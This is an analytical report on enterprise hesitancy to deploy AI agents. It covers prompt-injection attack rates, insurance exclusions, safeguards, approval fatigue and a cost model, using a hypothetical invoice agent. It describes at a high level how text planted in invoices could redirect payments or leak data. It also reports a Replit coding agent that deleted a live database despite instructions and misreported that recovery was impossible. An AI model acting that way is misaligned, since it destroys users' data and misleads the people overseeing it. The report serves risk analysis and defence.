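Attack success rates have fallen, but they vary widely by setting. Developers publish them in system cards, which report a model's safety tests. The security vendor NeuralTrust compares two tests in the card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a family of three models from 2026. Two of the models had perfect scores against known attacks arriving through connectors, which link a model to outside services, and the third scored 0.999. On a harder test involving search and tool calls, the three scored between 0.897 and 0.946. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, about 5% to 10% succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap between attacks typed directly into a chat, which rarely worked, and attacks hidden in outside content, which are the kind the invoice agent faces.

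Newer models resist prompt injection better. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model in the older family. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model achieved the best result yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, though neither company describes its model as immune.

A low success rate per attempt may not protect a mailbox that anyone can write to, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 63%. Anthropic measured this effect for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with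 them.

Those results are bad, but repeating attacks helped the attackers less than it would have if every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success. In that case, 20 attempts would have produced a 98% success rate. The model evidently resisted some attacks however often the testers repeated them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. This doesn't prove immunity, because the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5% per attempt.

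The first premise is therefore true, but it proves less than it seems to. A deployer can choose settings in which attacks rarely work. As OpenAI's comparison with scams implies, nobody can rule out attacks on human staff either. In 2024, criminals impersonated senior executives of the engineering firm Arup on video calls and persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million. Companies still let employees make payments. If agents are different, it must be because of how much damage they can do or how little companies know about that damage.

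### The second premise: how much damage agents have done

Incidents with agents are common. In an EMA survey of 202 technology and security leaders, published in August 2026, 65% said that an agent had acted outside its intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). Nearly 29% of all respondents reported a measurable impact on their organisation, and 35.6% had caught a near miss before it caused material harm.

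SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* lists data exposure, operational disruption, financial loss and reputational damage as measurable impacts. An afternoon of disruption and a ruinous leak would therefore count equally. The figures show that agents often go wrong, but not how likely or how large the worst losses are. Agents can also act out of scope without an attacker, by misreading their instructions. The sample leaned towards companies with something to report, since all respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. Cequence paid for the research and sells protection for agents.

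A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 65% of organisations had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year. Respondents reported effects such as data exposure (61%) and operational disruption (43%). These figures suggest that incidents are frequent, but they don't measure their cost either.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his project's live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent wrote that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin managed to restore the data. With no working backup, the loss could have been permanent. Nobody had attacked the agent, but the access that let it delete the database would have been equally useful to an attacker.

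Lists of AI losses include larger sums, but mostly for other kinds of incidents. CSIS illustrates the range with 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, the $25 million that Arup lost, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. These sums differ by a factor of more than a million, which makes an average hard to estimate. However, none of these cases involved an attacker hijacking a company's agent. At Arup, the criminals deceived a person, and the claim against Google is still only a claim.

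The evidence for open-ended damage therefore comes mainly from what agents can access. In the EMA survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the least access that their tasks required. About 47% had no reliable inventory of their agents, and a company that doesn't know which agents it runs can't state a ceiling on the losses they might cause. A daily payment limit caps total losses only if someone notices the theft quickly. Only 32.2% of respondents could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work.

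These companies face unbounded risk partly because of their own choices. They could list their agents, remove unused access and set payment limits without any advance in AI research. They would still face the risk from the access that an agent needs, such as the invoice agent's access to suppliers' prices and bank details.

### The third premise: whether companies avoid open-ended losses

Most EMA respondents had seen an agent exceed its scope, yet about 46% of the sample were already scaling agents across several departments and production workflows. If companies strictly avoided the risk of open-ended losses, far fewer would have deployed agents.

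The evidence better supports a weaker premise, that the risk of unbounded losses sometimes decides whether a company deploys an agent. About 30% of agent pilots had ended in an indefinite pause or a formal cancellation, and security was a major factor in 48.5% of these cases, or roughly 15% of all pilots. That is a substantial share, but "security" could mean many things, including a loss that the company had estimated and found too high. Survey respondents were not asked whether a ceiling on losses would have kept the pilot going.

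Companies also accept the risk of open-ended losses in other parts of their business. A delivery driver can cause a crash with many victims, and a faulty product can injure thousands of people. Companies accept these risks partly because insurers cover much of the loss they could not afford. If insurers refused to cover agents, the third premise would look more plausible.

### What insurers' reluctance reveals

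Insurers specialise in pricing rare, large losses, so their behaviour is a useful test of whether losses from agents are unusually hard to bound. But an insurer's exposure, unlike a deployer's, is limited by the policy. An insurer that sells $5 million of cover will normally pay no more than that, whatever the agent does. If insurers still hold back, the lack of a ceiling on a single company's loss can't be the whole reason.

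In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the insurance industry's Geneva Association, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) examined generative AI against nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner proposed in 1982 to judge whether private insurers can cover a risk. Three problems stood out: excessive maximum losses, large average losses, and information asymmetry, meaning the customer knows more about the risk than the insurer does. They considered generative AI in general and described these problems as applying at least in the short term.

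The invoice agent is an example of information asymmetry. The company knows, or could find out, which files the agent can open, but the insurer has to rely on what the company tells it. Once insured, the company may take less care. The companies with the riskiest agents also have the strongest reason to buy cover. Jia and colleagues found a hint of this when they surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance. Firms that were more exposed to generative AI, or had suffered worse failures with it, wanted insurance more.

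Insurers worry about the maximum loss mainly because many customers could have losses at the same time. An insurer can pay for one hijacked agent out of the premiums of a thousand customers, but only if the other 999 agents keep working. If a flaw in a shared model lets attackers into all of them, every customer claims at once. Insurers' reluctance is therefore good evidence that losses may be correlated and hard to estimate, but weaker evidence that a single deployer can't cap its own loss.

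### Exclusions and silent cover

Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard forms to exclude generative AI from commercial general liability insurance. The forms come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes policy wording that many American insurers use. According to Rosanes, an insurer can use them to exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. A hijacked invoice agent is more likely to lose money or leak data than to cause these harms. CSIS notes that separate cyber policies still cover privacy and security breaches involving AI, but covering the loss of financial assets requires a crime policy, which most companies don't have.

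The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion, for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under this wording, a company might lose cover for claims about its invoice agent and also for an ordinary dispute in which the plaintiff merely alleges that AI played a part. The company would then have to bear more losses itself, even if the probability of an attack stayed the same.

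Many other insurers have filed for exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of the requests, according to a news report that CSIS cites. Insurers do not always use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion.

Most of companies' insurance cover for AI agents comes from policies that don't mention agents. Insurers call this cover "silent" because the policy neither includes nor excludes the risk. A July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI among others, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* adds that insurers have left these risks largely unpriced and often haven't noticed them.

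While it lasts, silent cover may give a company several million dollars of protection against its agent's mistakes at no extra cost. But the company can't rely on this protection, because it may not find out whether the policy applies until a court decides. Silent cover may therefore reduce the loss without setting a ceiling that the company can state in advance.

AIUC also described a severe event that would cause around $100 billion in direct losses. Rosanes stresses that this is a scenario, not a forecast. It concerns the whole economy, so it doesn't help a single deployer estimate its own loss. AIUC certifies and insures agents, and some people in the industry consider its warnings overblown. Its co-founder Rajiv Dattani may be right when he says that legal liabilities have held back wider AI use at larger companies, but he also hopes to win those companies as customers.

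### Whether the insurers' retreat slows adoption

CSIS argues that, for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is "effectively prohibited", and that insurers' exclusions will therefore slow the adoption of AI. Its main analogy is to 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off access to insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports required that insurance, so most tankers could no longer carry the oil, and Iran's exports plummeted.

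Tankers stopped because ports turned away uninsured ships, but no comparable rule prevents an accounts department from using an uninsured agent, which weakens the analogy. CSIS's better argument is that business customers routinely refuse suppliers who can't prove they have the relevant cover. A small firm that processes invoices for other companies could lose contracts if its policy excluded AI, though a large company that uses an agent on its own invoices wouldn't face that pressure.

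Adoption of agents grew while insurers were reducing coverage. The ISO exclusion forms took effect in January 2026, and by August nearly half of the companies in the EMA survey were scaling agents across several departments. This is good evidence that the exclusions have not stopped adoption, but adoption might have grown faster without them.

The timing also weakens the objection. CSIS says that most existing policies still cover AI and that the exclusions could become normal at the next round of renewals. Its claim is therefore largely a forecast, which growth up to August 2026 can't refute. The growth of exclusions so far also can't explain much of the hesitancy that surveys have already measured. A security team that removed an agent's payment tool in spring 2026 probably didn't do so because of a policy its company had yet to renew.

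The history of cyber insurance is a stronger reason to doubt that businesses will wait for insurance before deploying agents. Insurers removed digital losses from general policies during the 2000s and 2010s, and a mature market for separate cyber policies took about 20 years to develop. Businesses kept connecting their systems to the internet throughout. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect AI to follow a similar path, and argued in May 2026 that concerns about its insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. CSIS replies that AI is spreading faster and that its losses are more closely correlated. Both points may be true and could explain why insurers might struggle, but neither shows that their customers would wait for coverage.

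Businesses' demand for insurance against AI risks is a poor guide to whether they will use AI without it. More than 90% of respondents to the Geneva Association's survey wanted such insurance, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. Yet they worked for businesses that already used generative AI, and demand was strongest in the countries that used it most. When Jia and colleagues asked firms what made adoption difficult, about a third named a shortage of talent, and a similar share named poor data or trouble integrating it.

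CSIS also has an interest in the matter, because the nonprofit Fathom funded its paper and developed the idea it recommends, which is that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Better evidence may arrive soon, because states vary widely in their approval of AI exclusions. If losing cover slows adoption, companies that lose AI cover at renewal should start to deploy fewer or narrower agents than similar companies that keep it.

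## The capability-control trade-off: safeguards that make an agent less useful

Most ways to limit the losses an agent can cause also restrict what it can do, which makes it less useful. This is the capability-control trade-off. Insurance is an exception because it pays for a loss without changing the agent.

### Lost usefulness and the other costs of a safeguard

The capability-control trade-off covers only what an agent can no longer do because of a safeguard. Suppose the accounts department wants its invoice agent to pay only into bank accounts on an approved list. A programmer needs two weeks to connect the list to the agent, the security team then takes a month to test the connection, and clerks must confirm every change to the list on a second screen. This engineering work, delay and inconvenience fall outside the trade-off. The trade-off is that the agent can't pay a supplier who isn't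 on the list, so a clerk pays that supplier by hand.

A safeguard involves a capability-control trade-off if the agent would do less useful work even if the safeguard were free, took effect at once and needed no attention from anyone. Hiring programmers can reduce an engineering cost, but it can't restore work that the agent is no longer allowed to do.

A safeguard that takes a lot of maintenance can make an agent less useful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about the company's coding agent, describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools so that they cannot do damage elsewhere. Sandboxing is safe, but the developer has to configure each new capability. A developer who tires of this work may leave a tool switched off, and the agent then can't use it.

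Human approval is harder to classify because its effect depends on how often the agent needs it. Approving one action a day is an inconvenience, but if a clerk has to read every invoice before the agent may pay it, the company loses the labour saving it wanted from the agent. Counting finished tasks would miss this loss, since an agent that pays 200 bills with 200 approvals has finished all its tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore measures autonomy separately from task completion, by counting how often an agent needs a human.

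### Why risk rises with an agent's freedom

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI systems by how much control people have handed over. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote. At the third level, it chooses which tool to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth it also decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance.

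The invoice agent shows why each level adds risk. If the model can only sort emails into invoices and everything else, an attacker who plants text can at worst get an email misfiled. If it also fills in the payment form, the attacker can change the payee. If it plans several steps, the attacker could get it to look up what each supplier charges and email the list to a competitor. If it writes its own code, the attacker could get it to copy the whole mailbox with a script that nobody at the company had anticipated.

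Mitchell and colleagues set out the benefits and risks that greater autonomy brings for 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Their entry on flexibility shows why the trade-off exists. The bank account connection that lets an agent buy things for its owner also lets it drain the account. On security, they note that developers control the code available to an agent at the first four levels of autonomy and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth level, the agent may create breaches that its developers did not foresee. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) states that higher autonomy improves speed and coverage, while limits on autonomy reduce the damage an agent can do but make it less adaptable.

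This is a conceptual argument based on product descriptions, industry surveys and earlier research, and the paper does not measure how often agents cause harm at each level. More possible harms do not necessarily mean more expected harm, because a company may give an agent more control precisely when a better model makes fewer mistakes. The conclusion that full autonomy has no clear benefit is also doubtful. The paper itself says that an agent gives more assistance as its autonomy rises, and supporters of full autonomy hope that it could counter human error or help solve global problems. The trade-off depends only on the weaker claim that some of the access that makes an agent useful also makes it dangerous, which the bank account example supports.

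### The Perils of Agency

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence that developers face this trade-off in their work. It draws on interviews with 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, all of whom had worked on an agent for users and tried to deal with its risks. The agents did jobs such as customer support, IT and banking.

Before the interview, each developer described the product and rated how relevant various risks were to it. The researchers picked five of the relevant risks at random, and the developer ranked them by importance and explained the order. The developer then chose one risk that the team had tried to reduce and drew a bow-tie analysis of it.

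A bow-tie analysis is a diagram with the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The developer adds preventive controls between each cause and the risk, to make the risk less likely, and protective controls between the risk and each consequence, to reduce the harm. For the invoice agent, the risk might be a payment to the wrong account. One cause is text planted in an invoice, and the list of approved accounts is a preventive control. One consequence is that the money can't be recovered, and having the bank hold each transfer for a day is a protective control. The interviewers asked about the challenges and trade-offs of each control.

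Developers traced many of their risks to the qualities that made their products agents, and many of their controls limited those qualities. Ten worried about attacks on or damage to the tools and systems their agents could reach, and eight worried that an agent acting alone would break the rules they had given it. Nineteen worried about inaccuracy, which gets worse as errors build up over a long task.

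| What the control limited | Developers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 15 | Fixing some actions or the format of responses in advance |
| Tools and environment | 8 | Giving each tool one narrow, specific purpose |
| Autonomy | 7 | Asking the user to confirm an action such as a deletion |
| Goals | 5 | Giving the agent only easier problems |

The four counts happen to add up to 35, but they do not cover the whole sample. Some developers used several of these controls, and one of them appears under both goals and adaptability.

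Other common controls did not restrict the agent in this way. Fourteen developers checked the agent's actions or results, often with a second model, and 14 relied on ordinary software practices such as backups and testing. Thirteen made the agent's behaviour more visible to users. One developer's IT agent checked whether an alert had cleared and tried again if it hadn't, which made it better at fixing faults. Lee and colleagues conclude that reducing an agent's risks often means making it less of an agent. Their counts support this conclusion but include exceptions.

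Twelve developers said that safeguards reduced an agent's performance. One said of the agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Twenty-two complained of the engineering effort needed to build each control and maintain it as risks change. Ten said that safeguards competed with business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure. Lee and colleagues treat the tension between capability and control as their central finding, but nearly twice as many developers in this sample mentioned engineering effort as lost performance.

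Seventeen developers worried that the controls were inconsistent. Many controls use a language model, so they can fail in the same unpredictable ways as the agent. If a second model checks the invoice agent's payments, it may misread the same invoice. One developer called such a control "another point of failure". A team can therefore make an agent less useful without knowing how much safer it has become.

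### From an adaptive agent to a predefined workflow

One participant, P7, builds an IT agent that searches Jira, a program companies use to track faults and requests. The agent originally found records by matching keywords. P7 then had it turn users' questions into searches in Jira's query language, which made it more adaptable but came "at a cost of repeatability". By the time of the interview, P7 had made the agent less adaptable again and described it as a "predefined workflow".

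Suppose an employee asks whether anyone else in the Berlin office has had trouble with the new laptops. Keyword matching finds records that contain "Berlin" and "laptop" but misses a report that gives only the model number. An adaptive agent can look up the model number, search for it and narrow the results to Berlin. But if a colleague words the question differently, the agent may write a different search and return a different list. If a list is wrong, the developer may be unable to reproduce the mistake in order to fix it.

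A predefined workflow takes the same steps in the same order every time. It might identify the device, search for information about it and summarise the results. The developer can test each step and predict what the product will do. But if an employee asks whether the laptops fail more often than last year's model, the workflow can't answer because it has no step for comparing two models.

P7's change meets the test for a trade-off because even a free and instant switch to the workflow would have left such questions unanswered. It is also a narrowed deployment. The study does not measure how much users lost, and they may hardly have noticed if nearly all of them ask the same few kinds of question.

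P7 was concerned about repeatability, which is a reliability issue rather than a security one. The trade-off can therefore arise when nobody expects an attack, and restricting an agent does not by itself show that its deployer fears one.

The change also affects whether surveys should count the product as an agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it plans, acts, observes the result and repeats. A fixed workflow may not qualify, so one survey could record P7's product as an agent in production while a stricter one would leave it out.

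### Reluctance to add safeguards and reluctance to deploy

All 35 participants were already building agents, so the study could not include companies that rejected an agent because safeguards would have made it useless. The participants also worked for one employer, whose tools and deadlines may be unusual. The interviewers asked directly about trade-offs, which may have led some developers to name one, while others may have faced one without mentioning it. For these reasons, 12 out of 35 is a poor estimate of how common the problem is among developers.

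More importantly, the study mostly records reluctance to add safeguards, not reluctance to deploy. One team with limited engineering time "prioritized other functionalities first". A team that finds a safeguard too burdensome may launch without it, in which case the trade-off makes the agent less safe without slowing its adoption.

The trade-off causes hesitancy only if somebody with authority insists on the safeguard, which forces the team to choose between a weaker agent and no agent. According to Reid and colleagues, this happens when an organisation's risk assessors review an agent. Conventional risk assessment requires a list of everything a system will do, and nobody can write that list for an agent with a broad remit. Many agents never get past the experimental stage because the assessors will not approve behaviour they can't characterise. Teams usually get approval by restricting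 the agent's actions until the list is short enough, which leaves mostly narrow, procedural tasks.

This account supplies the step missing from the IBM interviews, and it fits the restrictions on high-value projects that leaders reported to EMA. But Reid and colleagues consulted only ten people about industry practice and do not count the agents that assessors blocked or narrowed. EMA's survey does not show how much the restrictions reduced usefulness.

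Individual developers also restrict agents without an assessor telling them to. In the interviews for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), one developer described his alarm when he realised during a coding session that the agent could run scripts on his computer. Several participants limited their agents' permissions because they feared unintended actions, and they did so without guidance from their employers.

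It is less clear that people weigh the trade-off task by task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how independently they let the agents work on 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. If developers gave agents less freedom wherever a mistake would be more dangerous, differences between activities should have explained much more. The remaining 70% may include judgements about particular tasks that developers don't share, but how much freedom an agent gets seems to depend more on who is using it than on any common view of which work is risky.

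### Removing access the agent never needed

Some restrictions don't make an agent less useful. If the invoice agent can open the company's personnel files, the security team can remove that access. This reduces the damage it could do, and the agent will still pay bills exactly as before.

An experiment in *Eta Given Delta* (2026) shows that some kinds of access help an agent more than others. Agents investigated software faults using system logs, a team chat program and a project-planning tool. Removing the chat and planning tools did not significantly change the agents' accuracy, but removing the logs lowered it noticeably. The paper suggests that the extra tools could mislead an agent, because colleagues' discussions of a fault may blame the wrong part of the code.

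Access to an unnecessary tool can make a model perform much worse. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on 500 questions, with and without a tool that was related to the question but not needed to answer it. The models answered 98.2% of the questions without the tool and 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. The effect varied greatly between models, and most agents do more complex work than answering questions. But removing a tool evidently improves some systems, apart from any security benefit.

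Withholding a powerful tool from an agent may also prevent damage, because the agent can't then choose it when a less powerful one would do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents commonly made this choice, and did so more often after a temporary failure. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little after such failures.

Many companies seem able to restrict their agents without making them less useful, since most companies in EMA's August survey did not limit their agents to the access they needed. A company that hesitates to deploy an agent with unnecessary access can't attribute its hesitation to the capability-control trade-off until it has removed that access.

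It is hard to know in advance what an agent will never need. An invoice agent has no use for the personnel files, but it may need the folder of supplier contracts twice a year to settle a disputed price. The more open-ended an agent's job is, the fewer restrictions are certain to leave it just as useful, because much of the value of an agent such as a general office assistant lies in tasks that nobody has listed.

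### An undo function

An undo function can make an agent more useful because it limits the damage from a mistake without stopping the agent from acting. If a company's bank holds every payment for 24 hours and lets the company cancel it, the company may allow the agent to send payments without asking first, since a clerk can review the day's list and stop any that look wrong.

Many developers want safeguards of this kind. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give their agents more autonomy. Of the 175 answers, 66% mentioned more reliable work, but 59% mentioned at least one of three other things: limits on what the agent can do (34%), a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to reverse its mistakes (19%).

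Limiting an agent in one way can therefore lead people to give it more freedom in another. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about agents' requests for permission. About 82% of those who answered the permission questions were more willing to grant a request when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. By the same reasoning, the accounts department might let the agent pay known suppliers without approval if it blocks payments to new accounts.

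The ability to recover can also help an agent finish its work. *AEROS*, a 2026 paper on software for robots, reports 100 trials of each of three setups in which one step failed half the time. The agent succeeded in 49% of trials with no second attempt, 79% with one retry, and 100% when it could also reset the failed step and plan again. The resets added less than two steps to the average task.

A reset could fix the failure in those trials, but many business actions can't be undone. Some of the IBM developers said they had made actions reversible, but two of them warned that this isn't possible for every action. A bank may recover a payment if the company reports it in time, but the company can't take back a leaked price list once a competitor has seen it.

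Retrying a request can make things worse. *UndoBench* (2026) tests what agents do when an action succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. An agent that retried the request carried out the action twice in 512 of 960 trials. For an invoice agent, that means paying the same bill twice. Attaching a unique key to each request, so that the receiving system could recognise a repeat, raised successful recovery on a wire-transfer task from 65% to 100%. This worked only where the receiving system supported such keys, so the deployer may depend on its bank for this safeguard.

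An undo function is thus a limited exception to the trade-off. A company that makes its agent reversible by removing every action that can't be undone has still restricted the agent. Lee and colleagues list reversible actions among the ways developers limited an agent's environment.

### Approval requests that people stop reading

Of the safeguards Wu and colleagues asked about, developers most often used approvals or warnings before risky actions (63%). If a person reads the requests, an approval step appears to be a plain case of the trade-off, because the agent loses some autonomy and the person takes back some of the work. But people can receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

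Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what the study was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

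The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have taken less care than they would at work. Those who saw 50 requests may also have differed from those who saw few. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which replaces most requests to the user with an automated check. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, and designs like it may weaken the trade-off. Anthropic adds that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Constant approvals may explain part of that gap, but the teams that adopted auto mode might have been more productive anyway.

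Independent studies also find that people often approve agents' actions without looking closely. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help, since 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who had not. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, about a third of respondents had become less careful with requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds "defeats the point" of using an agent to work faster.

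Some users turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request displayed a command without showing its effect on the user's files, so even an attentive person might have approved it. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often automatic approval causes no trouble.

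Letting people write their own rules in advance may not solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) reports a study in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants mostly chose to have the agent ask them, so they still had to answer requests, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

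Approval fatigue makes it hard to tell how much work an approval step adds or how much safety it provides. Suppose the invoice agent asks a clerk to approve 200 payments a day. Checking each one for two minutes would take six hours and 40 minutes, and the company would lose nearly all of the labour it hoped to save. A clerk who spends five seconds on each would finish in about 17 minutes, but would probably miss a misdirected payment.

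The company can partly avoid this choice by asking for approval less often. If only payments to new or changed bank accounts need approval, and there are ten of those a day, the clerk can spend two minutes on each and finish in 20 minutes. People seem to look harder at some kinds of request than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections may only mean that the user wanted the work done differently, but they still show that the user had read the plan.

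## How the two explanations depend on each other, and how to tell them apart

How many payments a clerk should check depends on how much the agent could lose, since six hours of checking a day would not be worthwhile to prevent a trivial theft. A company has to weigh the burden of a safeguard against the loss it prevents, so neither explanation fully accounts for hesitancy on its own.

### A model of the decision

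A deployer chooses a level of autonomy, a, and a set of safeguards, s, to make its net value as large as possible:

net value = V(a, s) − C(s) − E[L(a, s)]

V is the value of the agent's work, C is the cost of building and running the safeguards (including engineering effort and delay), and E[L] is the average loss from attacks. The capability-control trade-off is the fall in V when the deployer adds a safeguard.

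Suppose that in any year an attack succeeds with probability p and costs L, and that a safeguard would cap the loss at K. The safeguard is worth adding if

p × (L − K) > ΔV + C

where ΔV is the value of the work that the agent can no longer do. The left side is the average loss that the safeguard prevents, and the right side is its price.

A company narrows an agent's deployment only when the possible loss is serious and the safeguard takes away useful work. If the safeguard takes away no work, the company adds it, and even an enormous L causes no hesitancy. If L is barely larger than K, the company has little to guard against, so it leaves out a safeguard that would reduce the agent's work and runs the agent at full autonomy. The two explanations are therefore compatible, but they differ on what would have to change before companies gave their agents more freedom.

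Several published models have a similar structure. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, add the costs of automation and oversight to an expected loss, which they split into three factors: the chance of a failure, the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of that harm. In their model, the best level of automation falls as failures become more likely or more severe. It also falls as human oversight gets cheaper, because the company can then afford more of it. They assume that automation doesn't affect how often the system fails, which is doubtful for agents, since each new tool gives an attacker another way to attack the system.

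*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) counts human attention as a separate cost, alongside computing and expected losses. A company can then make a mistake either by paying an engineer for repetitive work that an agent could do safely, or by giving an agent work that is dangerous or hard to check. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) likewise weighs the cost of sending decisions to a person against the errors an agent makes when nobody checks its work.

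### The invoice agent with and without approval

Suppose the invoice agent saves a large company $500,000 a year when it works with full autonomy. Each year there is a 1% chance that an attack succeeds and costs the company an unknown amount, L. If a clerk has to approve payments, the agent saves only $300,000, but no attack can cost more than $50,000. The $300,000 already accounts for the clerk's wages, so C is zero.

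Full autonomy is worth $500,000 − 0.01L a year on average, and approval is worth $300,000 − 0.01 × $50,000, or $299,500. The two are equal when L is $20.05 million. If the company knew that an attack would cost $5 million, it would choose full autonomy, worth $450,000. At a known cost of $40 million, it would choose approval.

The company doesn't know L, so its choice depends on how it treats losses it can't rule out. Suppose it believes that nine attacks in ten would cost $1 million and the tenth would cost $50 million. The average loss is $5.9 million, so full autonomy is worth $441,000 and is still the better choice on average, even though a loss above $20.05 million is possible. A company that cares only about averages narrows the deployment only if it expects an average loss above $20.05 million. But if losses are so heavy-tailed that the company can't estimate an average, it may judge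 each option by the worst loss it can't rule out. It will then require approval if it can't rule out a loss above $20.05 million.

Software has caused losses of that size before. In August 2012, a faulty software release lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. No attacker or AI agent was involved, but the case shows how quickly an automated system can lose more than $20 million. Srivastava and Sah assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure does harm, and infer from the loss a 98% chance of failure per release. That calculation treats one actual loss as an average, and no one can tell from a single disaster how likely it was. An accounts manager who tries to estimate L from a few famous incidents has the same problem.

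Approval also helps only if the people doing it catch attacks. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If clerks caught the same share of attacks, the rest got through at full cost, and checking took just as long, approval would be worth its $200,000 only if L exceeded about $147 million. A company could then bear most of the cost of the trade-off and still have no limit on its losses.

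In this example, the company narrows the deployment instead of refusing it, because an agent that needs approval is still worth $299,500. It refuses only if integration costs more than that. Suppose connecting the agent to the bank and the company's records costs $350,000 a year. An agent that needs approval then loses the company $50,500 a year, and a fully autonomous one is worth only $150,000 − 0.01L, which is negative if L is above $15 million. A company that can't rule out a loss that large refuses the agent. This fits the surveys, in which narrowing was common and refusal was rare among companies already working with AI. It also implies that refusals should be more common where integration is expensive or a restricted agent has little left to do.

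### Insurance and a better safeguard

Now suppose the company can buy insurance for $150,000 a year that caps its share of any loss at $1 million. Full autonomy is then worth at least $500,000 − $150,000 − $10,000, or $340,000, which is more than approval is worth. Approval becomes the better choice only if the policy costs more than $190,500 a year.

The company can also learn about the risk from the policy's price. If the insurer expects to at least break even on a premium of $150,000, it must believe that the average attack would cost no more than $16 million. A company that shares this belief and cares only about averages would value the uninsured agent at $340,000 or more, so it would not need the policy. Insurance changes the decision for a company that is more cautious than its insurer or knows less about the risk. The example also assumes generous coverage. A policy capped at $20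 million would leave the company to pay $40 million of a $60 million loss.

A better safeguard improves on both options. Suppose the company replaces approval of every payment with a check on new bank accounts only, which keeps the $50,000 cap and costs $20,000 of the agent's value. The agent is then worth $480,000 − $500, or $479,500, which beats full autonomy without insurance whenever L is above $2.05 million. The company therefore no longer needs to know whether L is $5 million or $500 million. It has technically narrowed the deployment, but given up only 4% of the value.

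### Risk aversion and blame

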